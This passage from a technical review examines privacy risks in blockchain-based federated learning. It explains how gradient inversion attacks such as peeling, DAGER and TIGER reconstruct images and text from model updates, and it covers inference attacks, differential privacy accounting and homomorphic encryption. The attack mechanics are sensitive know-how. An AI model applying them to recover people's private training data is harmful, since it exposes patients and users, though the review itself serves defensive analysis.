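*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) describes an attack that applies the simple division repeatedly. It starts with neurons that only one example in the batch activates. The division recovers such an example exactly, however large the batch. Earlier attacks of this type stopped there, but this one subtracts the recovered example's contribution from the gradient and looks for neurons that now have only one example left.

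Suppose that, for the two images above, another neuron responds only to the first, so the attacker has already recovered that image, (0.6, 0.2). The attacker runs it through a copy of the model and finds that it contributed (−0.3, −0.1) to the first neuron's weight gradients and −0.5 to its bias gradient. Subtracting these from the totals of (−0.27, 0.17) and −0.2 leaves (0.03, 0.27) and 0.3. Dividing the remaining weight gradients by the remaining bias gradient gives (0.1, 0.9), the second image.

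To calculate an example's contribution, the attacker needs its label as well as its contents. The attacker tries each possible label and keeps the one for which the model's predicted bias gradient equals the observed one. A blend of several examples fails this test for every label, so the attacker can also use the test to identify genuine reconstructions without a copy of the original data.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the passive version of the attack on eight standard datasets, using a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table shows the share of examples recovered from one update for six of these datasets.

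| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| HARUS (phone sensor readings) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

For comparison, they put the limit of *SPEAR++* at about 65 examples in a network of the same width.

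Peeling stops when every remaining neuron responds to at least two unrecovered examples. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61 before stalling, in successive passes of 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3. It recovered the unusual images first because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else. If medical data behaves the same way, patients with the rarest conditions would be the most exposed.

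The attack works only if the first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU, although the later layers can take any form. The client must also send the gradient of a single FedSGD step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used randomly initialised weights and 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than the arithmetic in most training. They leave FedAvg to future work.

Many image models begin with convolutional layers, which scan an image in small patches, and the attack does not apply to these layers without modification. Such a model may still have a later fully connected layer. *SPEAR* recovered that layer's inputs almost perfectly for batches of 16 in a pretrained network of this kind. Those inputs are features that the earlier layers extracted, and reconstructing the images from them gave only approximate results.

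### Recovering text word by word

An attacker can't gradually adjust one word into another, as they can with the pixels of an image. *DAGER* (2024) instead takes advantage of the fact that a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the attacker can test each one in turn.

The model first converts each token into a list of d numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then enter a self-attention layer, in which the model relates the tokens to one another. One of this layer's weight gradients has the form

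∂L/∂W = Zᵀ (∂L/∂Q)

where Z holds the embeddings of all the tokens in the batch and Q is the result of multiplying them by the weights W. This is the same structure as in a fully connected layer, so the columns of the gradient are mixtures of the client's embeddings.

If embeddings had only three numbers each and the client's text contained two tokens, the gradient's columns would all lie in one plane, and so would the two tokens' embeddings. The embedding of any other token would almost certainly lie off the plane. With real embeddings, the plane becomes a space with as many dimensions as the batch has tokens. The attacker measures how far each vocabulary token's embedding lies from this space and keeps the tokens whose distance is close to zero.

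This gives the tokens but not which sentences they came from. To recover the sentences, the attacker uses the gradient of the second self-attention layer. In models such as GPT-2 and LLaMa-2, what the model computes at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can build each sentence from left to right. At each position, the attacker tries the candidate tokens, computes the second layer's input for each, and keeps those that pass the distance test on that layer's gradient.

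The method works as long as the total number of tokens is smaller than d. The basic version of GPT-2 has d = 768, and the attack recovered batches of 32 short sentences with 98–100% accuracy, measured by how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. It failed on most batches of 128. LLaMa-2 with 7 billion parameters has d = 4,096, and there the attack reached 98% to 99.7% accuracy even on batches of 128, but took more than two hours per batch. Larger models leak more because their token embeddings have more room to differ. BERT-type models are harder to attack because they process a whole sentence at once, so the attacker cannot reconstruct sentences from left to right. Accuracy against them ranged from 37% to 74% on batches of eight.

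To save bandwidth, clients that adapt a large model often use LoRA, which means they send an update for only a small set of added weights. This reduces the information in the update but does not remove the risk. *DAGER* recovered about 94–95% of the words from LoRA updates of a common size. For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) recovered recognisable pictures from LoRA updates, mostly in tests with one image at a time. The attack required the server to prescribe extra trainable components that reveal where each part of the picture belongs.

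### Learning facts without reconstructing the data

An attacker may learn private information without recovering the training data itself. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, finding out that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Property inference means finding out something about the training data as a whole, or about one batch of it, that the model isn't meant to learn.

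Melis, Song and colleagues demonstrated both in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019). For membership, they used a model that predicts people's gender from the places they visit. The model has separate weights for each place, and the gradient for those weights is zero unless someone in the batch has been there. The attacker could check which gradients were not zero and tell almost without error whether a known person's list of places was in the batch.

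To infer properties, their attacker calculates updates from its own data, with and without the property, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. When the model was learning to recognise gender from photographs, the attacker could detect when a particular person first appeared in another participant's photographs. That attack depends on watching updates over time. *Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes seeing each client's successive updates as a unique advantage of the central server, but every reader of a ledger can see them too if they are stored there in plaintext.

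### The case that the danger is overstated

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) raise the most thorough objection to premise 4 in *SoK*, a review they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested leading attacks under conditions closer to real training and concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Their experiments cover passive gradient matching on images, including versions that use an image generator to keep the guesses realistic. They make five main points.

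- **Local steps.** The summed gradients that FedAvg clients send proved much harder to invert than a single gradient. Du and colleagues measured the visual difference between originals and reconstructions on a scale where 0 means identical and anything above 0.1 counts as unrecognisable. For batches of four small photographs, one attack scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight.
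- **Stage of training.** They attacked nine image models over 100 rounds of training and succeeded only in the early rounds. With one of the models, reconstructions were useless after about round 15.
- **Compression.** Clients often round the numbers in an update to save bandwidth. Rounding each one to two bits, which allows only four values, stopped the attacks in a test with 100 clients and cost at most five percentage points of accuracy.
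- **Size and detail.** Gradient matching did well only on batches of fewer than 30 images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels. On larger images it tended to lose the private details. It could reproduce the outline of a clock, for example, but not the time.
- **Exact attacks.** Du and colleagues write that a passive attacker using algebra can recover only a single image, and only from a shallow model. They also consider the threat to language models limited.

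The last point is out of date, because *SPEAR* recovered exact batches of 20 from networks up to nine layers deep, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered most of the images in batches of 128. Their reconstructions are exact, so details such as the time on a clock would be correct. *DAGER* did the same for text in large language models. Guo and colleagues also dismiss algebraic attacks as impractical because they say such attacks need a server that tampers with the model, but none of these three does.

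The newer attacks also weaken the point about late training. When *SPEAR* targeted the fifth layer of a network, it recovered 83% of batches at the start of training and more than 95% after 5,000 steps, when it also ran much faster. The attack on GPT-2 starts from a fully trained model, and two further passes of fine-tuning hardly affected the attack. Peeling might be more sensitive to training, since the passive version was tested only on random weights.

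Compression to two bits probably still protects against the exact attacks, which depend on fine numerical detail. However, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) can recover text from updates made slightly imprecise by added noise, where *DAGER* fails.

Images are still harder to recover when clients take many local steps. Du and colleagues tested at most ten, while the FedAvg client described earlier takes 300. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary FedAvg resists gradient matching. Hatamizadeh and colleagues did recover medical images from some clients after a full pass through the local data, but they relied on batch-normalisation statistics, which are averages of values inside the network that some clients send along with their weights. Their attack also became harder as the number of local steps grew.

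Text is less safe. *DAGER* attacked a client that fine-tuned GPT-2 on 16 film reviews in batches of four. It recovered 95% of the words after ten passes, or 40 steps, and 96% after 20 passes. Recovery fell to 84% when the step size was five times as large. A likely reason is that small steps barely change the weights, so the gradients stay close to those at the starting weights, which the attacker knows.

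The size of an update also limits what it can reveal. Du and colleagues prove that if the batch contains more numbers than the gradient has entries, some different batch gives the same gradient. TBFL's network has 4,225 weights, and two colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels contain 6,144 numbers, so an update to a network of that size could not determine both photographs. An attacker who knows what photographs look like might still rule out most of the alternatives, and membership inference does not require a full reconstruction.

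Premise 4 is therefore true of many updates but not proven for all. An attacker can reconstruct a whole batch exactly from a single-step gradient of a suitable network, but nobody has shown comparable results for an image model after hundreds of local steps. In the second case, the protection comes from the way the client trains and would be the same with an ordinary server. It is not guaranteed, because the only evidence for it is that known attacks fail.

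### What a ledger adds for the attacker

A ledger can make some of the most powerful attacks harder, because they require a server that alters the model before sending it to a client. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted the biases of the first layer and recovered more than 90% of the examples from batches of several hundred on many datasets. In BlockFL, each device computes the shared model itself from the recorded updates, so nobody could secretly give one device an altered version.

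A ledger with plaintext updates mostly helps a passive attacker. According to Du and colleagues, an attacker needs at least the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples, and they assume that a server has all of these. In BlockFL, every reader of the ledger can get the gradient and the model, and devices declare their numbers of samples to claim rewards. The reader also has the model before and after each round, which is enough for the calculations that peeling requires.

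The attacker may also learn the training settings, such as the step size, the batch size and the number of local passes. Du and colleagues describe these as "typically unavailable to the server", but Hatamizadeh and colleagues treat the configuration files as exposed because the files pass through the server in the system they studied. A project that coordinates its clients through a smart contract has to give them common settings, and the contract is an obvious place to put them. Knowing the settings may not help the attacker much. When Du and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of them, the visual difference after ten local steps was 0.143, compared with 0.145 without that knowledge.

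An attacker may learn more from a long history of one client's updates than from a single update. If a client trains on the same 100 records every round, the attacker gets a new set of equations about the same unknowns each time the shared model changes, and a neuron may isolate a record that none isolated in the previous round. Diana and colleagues mention a 2025 attack that combines information from several rounds, although its results still get worse on ImageNet batches of more than 256 images. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attack one round at a time, so the benefit of a full history for peeling is unknown.

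The ledger also keeps updates from the early rounds, which leak more than later ones, available after training has ended. If a server discards updates after use, only someone watching during the early rounds can read them, but an outsider who copies the ledger later can still read the updates from round 1.

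## Differential privacy: adding noise before an update is posted

A client can limit what readers of a permanent record learn from its update by adding random noise before posting it. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. It limits how much any attacker can learn, whatever they already know and however much computing power they have. Long local training and rounding offer no such guarantee, because they protect an update only to the extent that known attacks fail on it.

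### The definition

Survey researchers used the same idea long before it was applied to machine learning. Suppose an interviewer asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader then says "yes" three-quarters of the time and anyone else says it a quarter of the time, so a "yes" doesn't prove that someone evaded tax. The interviewer can still estimate the overall rate. If 40% of the answers are "yes", about 30% of the people have evaded tax, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

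In this survey, a "yes" is three times as likely from an evader as from anyone else. Differential privacy puts a limit on ratios of this kind. Let M be a procedure that uses random numbers to turn a dataset into something published. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which means that they differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

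Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that whatever M publishes would have been nearly as likely if that person's data had been different. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which designers often set at around 0.00001. For the survey, ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0.

A smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a patient's record is in a hospital's data. If δ is zero, an output with ε = 0.5 can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 62%. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. A real attacker may learn much less.

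### Clipping an update and adding noise

No fixed amount of noise could hide an update of unlimited size, so the client first shortens any update that is too long. The length of an update u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The client picks a maximum length C, clips the update to it, and posts

ũ = u · min(1, C/‖u‖) + z

where each entry of z is a separate random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For example, the update (3, 4) has length 5. If C is 1, the client shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8) and then adds noise to both numbers.

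The amount of noise the client needs depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most the clipped update can differ between neighbouring datasets. That difference depends on which datasets count as neighbours. One definition compares the client's real update with an update of all zeros, which gives a sensitivity of C. Another compares any two updates the client might send. These could point in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 2C and the client needs twice as much noise for the same ε. The calculations below use the first definition unless stated otherwise.

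Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, give the standard rule for Gaussian noise, which holds for ε below 1:

σ ≥ Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.84. Noise with a standard deviation of ten times the sensitivity therefore gives an ε of about 0.48.

A low clipping threshold C distorts the larger updates, while a high one requires more noise. Calo and Lo observe that clipping and noise together reduce a model's accuracy, and that they reduce it more in federated learning because the participants' data differ.

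### Protecting one record or a whole client

The clipping described above protects a whole client, because it limits everything the client contributes to a round. A hospital that wants to protect each patient separately would instead clip the gradient of every training example and add noise to the average at each local step, a method known as DP-SGD. Someone who reads the resulting update cannot tell with much confidence whether a particular patient was in the data.

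Patient-level protection needs far less noise. If a hospital averages 1,000 clipped gradients, removing one patient's contribution changes the average by at most C/1,000. But this smaller amount of noise does not hide patterns across many records, such as how common a diagnosis is among the hospital's patients. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025) point out in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* that such patterns can be commercially and legally sensitive. The protection is also weaker for patients with several records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 per record becomes ε = 10 for a patient with 20 records.

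Whole-client protection has an advantage when clients take many local steps. Rangwala and colleagues explain that a client makes only one release per round if it clips and adds noise once, however long it trains beforehand. With DP-SGD, every local step counts as a separate release.

### Local and central noise

With central noise, a trusted server collects the exact updates, averages them and adds noise once. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, assume the server is honest and use central noise to protect clients from one another. They add noise with a standard deviation of kC/m to the average of m clients' updates, where C is the clipping length and k, the noise multiplier, is the ratio of the standard deviation of the noise in the sum to C.

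If the clients do not trust the server, each can add noise to its update before sending it, which is called local noise. When the server averages the updates, the noise from different clients partly cancels, and the noise left in the average has a standard deviation of kC/√m.

With 100 clients, C = 1 and k = 10, central noise leaves a standard deviation of 0.1 in the average, and local noise leaves 1, ten times as much. Reducing the local noise to 0.1 would require 10,000 clients. Rangwala and colleagues also find a factor of √m when they calculate the penalty for m equally weighted clients not relying on an aggregator to add the noise.

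Clients that post updates to a plaintext ledger have to use local noise, which they add before posting. Whoever adds central noise has to see the exact updates or their exact sum, and on such a ledger everyone would see the exact updates before that noise was added. BlockFL's devices could add noise to the average in the last step of each round, but the exact updates would already be in the block. *A Survey on Blockchain-Based Federated Learning and Data Privacy* (Chhetri, Gopali and colleagues, 2023) says that clients in blockchain systems typically upload their updates "as raw data".

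A designer can avoid local noise by keeping the updates off the ledger and having a trusted aggregator average them, add central noise and record only the new model. However, this brings back the server that the ledger was supposed to replace. Alternatively, each client can add a share of the noise if a cryptographic protocol reveals only the sum of the noisy updates.

Local noise also distorts the update more as the model grows, because every entry gets its own random number. McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network has 1,663,370 weights. If a client clips its update to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each entry, the noise vector has a length of about 12,900. Averaging over 100 clients reduces this to about 1,290, while the average update still has a length of at most 1. Training can work even when the noise is longer than the update, since the noise points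 in a new random direction each round and the useful part does not. But noise more than 1,000 times as long as the update would overwhelm most training, so designers who want local noise tend to accept a large ε or add noise to fewer numbers.

Li and colleagues take the second course and have clients add noise only to layers with large weights, varying the amount according to how far each layer has moved from the shared model. They report using 46% less noise on average than earlier methods. But the clients upload the remaining layers without noise, so any of those layers that depends on the data has no finite ε. Li and colleagues assume a fully trusted server, so only the server sees those layers, but on a plaintext ledger any reader could attack them.

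### Counting the rounds

A client that posts in every round gives readers a new noisy update each time. If its true update stayed roughly the same for 100 rounds, a reader could average the 100 posted versions and reduce the noise to a tenth. A guarantee for a single round therefore means little unless the client also tracks its privacy budget, the total privacy loss over all rounds.

The simplest method is to add up the ε of each round. At 0.48 per round, 100 rounds would give 48. This exaggerates the loss, because the noise is very unlikely to favour the attacker every time. Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a tighter total by measuring the loss in a different unit, ρ. One round of Gaussian noise costs

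ρ = Δ²/(2σ²)

and the costs of successive rounds simply add up. At the end, the client converts the total back to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) uses a closely related measure, Rényi differential privacy. For a sensitivity of 1, it gives the privacy loss over T rounds as αT/(2σ²), which is α times the total ρ. The analyst may choose the parameter α. Converting this loss to ε adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and choosing the α that minimizes ε gives the formula above.

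The table shows the result for noise of ten times the sensitivity and δ = 0.00001. The last column gives e^ε, the largest factor by which the probability of an output can change, ignoring δ.

| Rounds | Total ρ | ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 200 |
| 400 | 2 | 11.6 | 109,000 |

After 400 rounds, differential privacy guarantees almost no privacy. To keep ε at 1 over 100 rounds, the client would need to add noise of about 49 times the sensitivity in every round.

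The choice of neighbours has a large effect on ε. Suppose a client adds noise of 10C in each of 100 rounds. If the neighbours are its real update and an update of zeros, ε is 5.3. If they are any two possible updates, the sensitivity is 2C, so the same noise is only five times the sensitivity and ε is 11.6.

### What changes when the record is permanent

A ledger's permanence does not weaken differential privacy. Once a client has released a noisy update, no one can raise ε by computing on it without further access to the private data. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists this property, called post-processing, among the core ones. The original limit still applies even if an attacker copies the ledger and waits twenty years for a better algorithm, which encryption does not guarantee.

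The client must keep the noise secret. If it generates the noise from a short random seed and the seed leaks, anyone can recreate the noise and subtract it. The client also should not post a plain hash of the exact update alongside the noisy one, because readers could use the hash to check guesses about the data.

A client cannot undo the privacy loss from updates it has already posted. If a hospital finishes one project and joins another using the same patients' data, a reader can combine the two ledgers, so the hospital has to add up the privacy losses from both.

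A ledger also takes away a benefit that ordinary federated learning gets from choosing clients at random. Suppose a server secretly picks each client with a probability of 1% in each round. Someone who sees only the new shared model doesn't know whether a particular client took part, and it probably didn't. This uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. If a single round costs a known participant ε = 0.48, secret sampling reduces the cost to

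ln(1 + 0.01 × (e^0.48 − 1)) ≈ 0.006

A signed submission on a ledger shows that its sender took part, which removes any uncertainty about participation, so the client has to count the full privacy loss of 0.48. Changing addresses every round might restore some of that uncertainty, but only as long as nobody can link the addresses.

Two things still limit the privacy loss. First, a client's ε does not grow in rounds when it posts nothing, so if an independent random draw selects it for 4 rounds out of 400, its ε is about 0.98 instead of 11.6. Second, a hospital that uses DP-SGD can still choose its training batches at random and in secret. The ledger records that the hospital took part but not which patients' records it used in each step, so sampling still strengthens patient-level protection.

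### Noise in published blockchain designs

Sameera and colleagues list 18 blockchain systems that use differential privacy and classify the noise as local in 17 of them, as would be expected when everyone can read the updates. Eleven of the 18 systems use Laplace noise and five use Gaussian noise. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the Gaussian.

Laplace noise can achieve δ = 0, but it works poorly for updates with many entries. The amount of noise needed depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all the entries rather than on the update's Euclidean length. For an update of length 1 with 1,663,370 entries, that sum can be as high as 1,290.

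The list by Sameera and colleagues gives the type of noise and where the client adds it, but no ε, clipping length or number of rounds. Whether the noise provides a useful guarantee depends on those details. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "privacy hazards" for the pitfalls of putting the mathematics into practice. Two of the most basic are failing to limit the sensitivity and failing to count the releases.

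#### Home appliances

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain-Based Federated Learning for IoT Devices*, designed a system for manufacturers who want to learn how customers use their appliances. A customer's phone collects the data and passes it through the first layers of a neural network, which turn it into features. The phone scales each feature to lie between −√(N−1) and √(N−1), where N is the batch size, and adds Laplace noise with a scale of

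2√(N−1)/ε

A nearby server, which the customer does not have to trust, trains the remaining layers on the noisy features. The customer then uploads the trained model to IPFS and signs a hash of it for the ledger. Selected miners download the models, reject outliers and average the rest.

In the main tests, N is 64 and ε is 2, so each feature lies between about −7.9 and 7.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 11. Ten simulated customers each trained on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. Zhao and colleagues report at least 90% accuracy after two rounds when ε is above 1, and mention 97% within their tested range of 1 to 10. A third or fourth round could make the model worse, which they attribute to the extra noise.

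Zhao and colleagues bound the sensitivity for their noise, but only for a single feature value. Changing a whole image could change all 3,920 values that the remaining layers receive. If each value has ε = 2, simple addition limits the image's total ε to 7,840, even for one pass through the data. The customers make 40 passes in each of the two rounds, and Zhao and colleagues do not add up the privacy losses. Reusing one set of noisy features for every pass would add no privacy loss, but the features change because the first layers change during training.

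The phone also sends the true labels to the server without noise. Zhao and colleagues argue that post-processing protects the final model because the later layers train on noisy features, but this does not cover the labels, or the first layers, which the phone adjusts using the original data. If a customer also posts the first layers, those layers need their own noise. The noise on the features may still make reconstruction difficult in practice, but ε = 2 is not a privacy guarantee for an image or a customer.

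Sameera and colleagues describe this system as adding noise to the gradient. The difference matters when checking the guarantee, because a limit on one feature value is not a limit on a client's update.

#### Traffic, factories and removable noise

Qi and colleagues' traffic prediction system adds Gaussian noise to the updates that vehicles send to a group of approved validators. Chhetri and colleagues report that the system predicted traffic more accurately than several alternatives, but they do not give its ε. Accuracy alone does not show how well the updates are protected, because a client can preserve accuracy by adding very little noise.

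In a system for industrial devices by Xu and colleagues, the clipping length changes automatically during training. Sameera and colleagues explain that this is meant to reduce the effect of the noise on accuracy. Updates usually shrink as a model improves, so the clipping length can be shortened and less noise added. But if a device chooses the length from its exact updates, the choice depends on private data. The device would have to calculate the length from noisy values or count the choice against the privacy budget.

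Chen and colleagues instead have clients generate noise from random seeds, and the aggregators subtract it after combining the updates. Sameera and colleagues classify this as local differential privacy, but because the noise is removed, it works like a mask. It can hide an individual update from anyone without the seeds, but it provides no output privacy because the final model contains none of the noise.

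### Noise from a generative network

Three of the systems that Sameera and colleagues list use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the noise. In a GAN, two networks train against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator is trained to tell it from real data. The trained generator is meant to disguise an update while damaging the model less than ordinary noise would.

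Wan, Qu and colleagues proposed one of these systems in *Privacy-preserving blockchain-enabled federated learning for B5G-Driven edge computing* (2022). According to Chhetri and colleagues, its generator recreates the parameters that a device has trained. The discriminator and a third component, the "DP-identifier", then assess the result. The DP-identifier is supposed to recognise whether synthetic data complies with differential privacy.

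No such component can tell from the output alone whether a device has complied with differential privacy. Suppose a device posts the numbers (0.7, 0.1). It might have drawn them from a suitable noise distribution, or it might follow a rule that always posts (0.7, 0.1) for its current dataset and something else for any other. The output is the same, but the second rule identifies the dataset with certainty. Differential privacy depends on the probabilities of all the outputs the device could have posted, for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Testing many outputs can expose a bad procedure, but only a proof can establish that ε holds for every pair.

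If the generator learns from the device's private parameters, the noise it produces may depend on the private data, unlike Gaussian noise, whose distribution the designer fixes in advance. To guarantee differential privacy, the designer would then have to limit how much the private data can influence the generator.

*GS-WGAN* (2020) uses differential privacy to protect a GAN as it is trained. It clips the gradients that pass from the discriminator to the generator and adds ordinary Gaussian noise to them. Each client keeps its discriminator and sends only gradients with respect to the generated samples, which are much smaller than a full model update. In a test on handwritten characters from many clients, this method produced better samples than an earlier federated GAN, with an ε 10,000 times smaller.

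*Federated Learning for COVID-19 Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) takes a similar approach with a blockchain. Hospitals jointly train a GAN to produce artificial medical images, and each adds Gaussian noise to its gradients with DP-SGD. This is a sounder starting point than inspecting the outputs, but the paper gives only ε for its privacy guarantee. Gaussian noise always requires a δ above zero as well, because rare noise values can reveal more than any fixed ε allows.

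### TIGER and the trouble with small noise

Some designers add a little noise, hoping to disrupt gradient inversion without harming the model. This works against the attack in *DAGER*, because even slight noise puts the correct tokens outside the strict threshold of its distance test.

TIGER, which Kalikman and colleagues published in June 2026, starts with guessed embeddings and gradually moves them closer to the spaces that the gradients reveal, instead of depending on a strict threshold. It combines evidence from up to 15 layers, so an error in one layer matters less. Like DAGER, it rebuilds text from left to right when the model processes text in that order.

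Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens. They added Gaussian noise to every entry of the gradient. The table shows how well TIGER recovered the text, measured by ROUGE-1. This score compares the tokens in the reconstruction with those in the original, regardless of order, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One passage | Batch of eight passages |
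|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

*DAGER* scored zero at every nonzero noise level. In a separate test, Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different amounts of noise and found little loss of accuracy until the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. A designer who judged the noise only by its effect on accuracy could therefore choose a level at which an attacker still recovers most of a short passage.

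Larger batches gave much more protection, and so did using a model that processes a whole passage at once. With that type of model, noise of only 0.00001 reduced the score for one passage from 90.8 to 48.1. TIGER has not been shown to work at noise levels between 0.001 and 0.01, where training would still work well.

Noise can also obscure the batch size, which an exact gradient usually reveals. However, *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) reports that an image attack can often do as well or better when the attacker moderately overestimates the batch size. Bouros and Liavas count only the best reconstructions, reasoning that a person can easily discard the bad ones.

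Kalikman and colleagues describe TIGER as the first attack to succeed in federated learning "defended" by differential privacy, but the noise in their main test does not give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They do not clip the gradients in that test, so nothing limits the sensitivity and no finite ε follows from the noise level. If a client had first clipped its gradient to length 1, the noise of 0.001 would be a thousandth of the sensitivity, and with δ = 0.00001 the formula would give an ε of about 505,000 for a single round. For an ε of 0.48 with the same noise, the client would have to clip the gradient to a length of 0.0001.

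The privacy that heavy noise provides also has to be calculated. *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025) describes an experiment in which clients clipped their updates and added a deliberately large amount of Gaussian noise. Accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower than for models the clients trained alone, but the paper gives no ε or δ. The researchers could have calculated how much privacy the noise provided from the clipping length, the noise level and the number of rounds.

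An attack may still fail when ε is large, but the client is then relying on the limits of known attacks. This is a particular problem on a permanent ledger. If a client had posted a single-passage gradient with noise of 0.0001 in 2024, *DAGER* would have failed to recover the text, but anyone who kept a copy of the ledger could have tried again with TIGER two years later.

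## Homomorphic encryption: adding up updates without decrypting them

Local noise protects an update by distorting it, which makes the shared model less accurate. Encryption hides an update without distorting it, but with ordinary encryption nobody could average the updates without decrypting them first. Homomorphic encryption removes that obstacle by letting people compute on ciphertexts, the encrypted form of the data. Averaging mostly requires addition, so an additive scheme is enough:

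Dec(Enc(u) ⊕ Enc(v)) = u + v

Enc encrypts with a public key, Dec decrypts with the matching secret key, and ⊕ combines two ciphertexts. Anyone can perform ⊕ without the secret key. According to *PoCoFL* (2026), a framework for checking that federated learning follows agreed rules, the UK's data-protection regulator recommends adding homomorphic encryption to federated learning.

On a ledger, a round could work as follows:

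1. The clients generate a public key and post it. They also generate a secret key, or shares of one, which they can keep for later rounds.
2. Each client trains, multiplies its update by its number of records, and encrypts the result with the public key.
3. The client signs the ciphertext and posts it.
4. Validators or a smart contract combine the ciphertexts into an encryption of the weighted sum.
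5. The key holders decrypt that one ciphertext and post the sum.
6. Each client divides the sum by the total number of records and updates the shared model.

Every validator that repeats step 4 gets the same ciphertext, so the nodes can still check the aggregation. They cannot test whether a particular update improves the model, because that would require reading it.

### A worked example with Paillier

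The Paillier scheme, published in 1999, adds hidden numbers by multiplying their ciphertexts. The key's owner picks two secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and a number g, usually n + 1. To encrypt a whole number m, a client picks a random number r and computes

c = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after dividing by n².

With the tiny primes 5 and 7, n is 35, g is 36 and n² is 1,225. One client encrypts 4 using r = 2, and another encrypts 7 using r = 3:

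36⁴ · 2³⁵ mod 1225 = 88

36⁷ · 3³⁵ mod 1225 = 1097

A validator multiplies 88 by 1,097 and takes the remainder, which is 986. The powers of g combine into 36¹¹ and the random parts into 6³⁵, so a client encrypting 11 with r = 6 would also get 986. The validator has added 4 and 7 without learning either number or their sum.

To decrypt, the key's owner uses the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which is 12. Raising 986 to the 12th power modulo 1225 removes the random part and gives 946. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 35 gives 27, which is the remainder of 12 × 11 after division by 35. Multiplying 27 by 3 undoes the multiplication by 12, because 12 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 81, which leaves a remainder of 11, the decrypted value.

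Anyone who can factor 35 can work out the 12 and decrypt. Real keys use an n of 2,048 or 3,072 bits, which is far too large to factor with publicly known methods on existing computers.

The random number r prevents the guessing attack that works on plain hashes, because the same message can have many ciphertexts. For example, encrypting 4 with r = 3 gives 1,062 instead of 88.

Paillier works on whole numbers, so clients multiply decimals by a large constant and round the results. They represent negative numbers as values just below n. The total also has to fit within the range set by n, since in this example a sum of 40 would decrypt to 5.

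### CKKS and BFV

Newer schemes encrypt thousands of numbers at once. Of these, researchers most often use BFV, which gives exact sums of whole numbers, and CKKS, which gives approximate sums of decimals, for model updates. Both rely on a problem called ring learning with errors, in which adding a small random error to each equation makes otherwise easy equations very hard to solve.

Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, write a ciphertext in the simplest version of these schemes as a pair:

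(c₀, c₁) = (−a·s + e + Δm, a)

Here s is the secret key, a is random, e is the small error, and Δ is a scaling factor that makes the message m much larger than the error. All arithmetic is modulo a number q. The key's owner computes c₀ + c₁·s, which leaves Δm + e.

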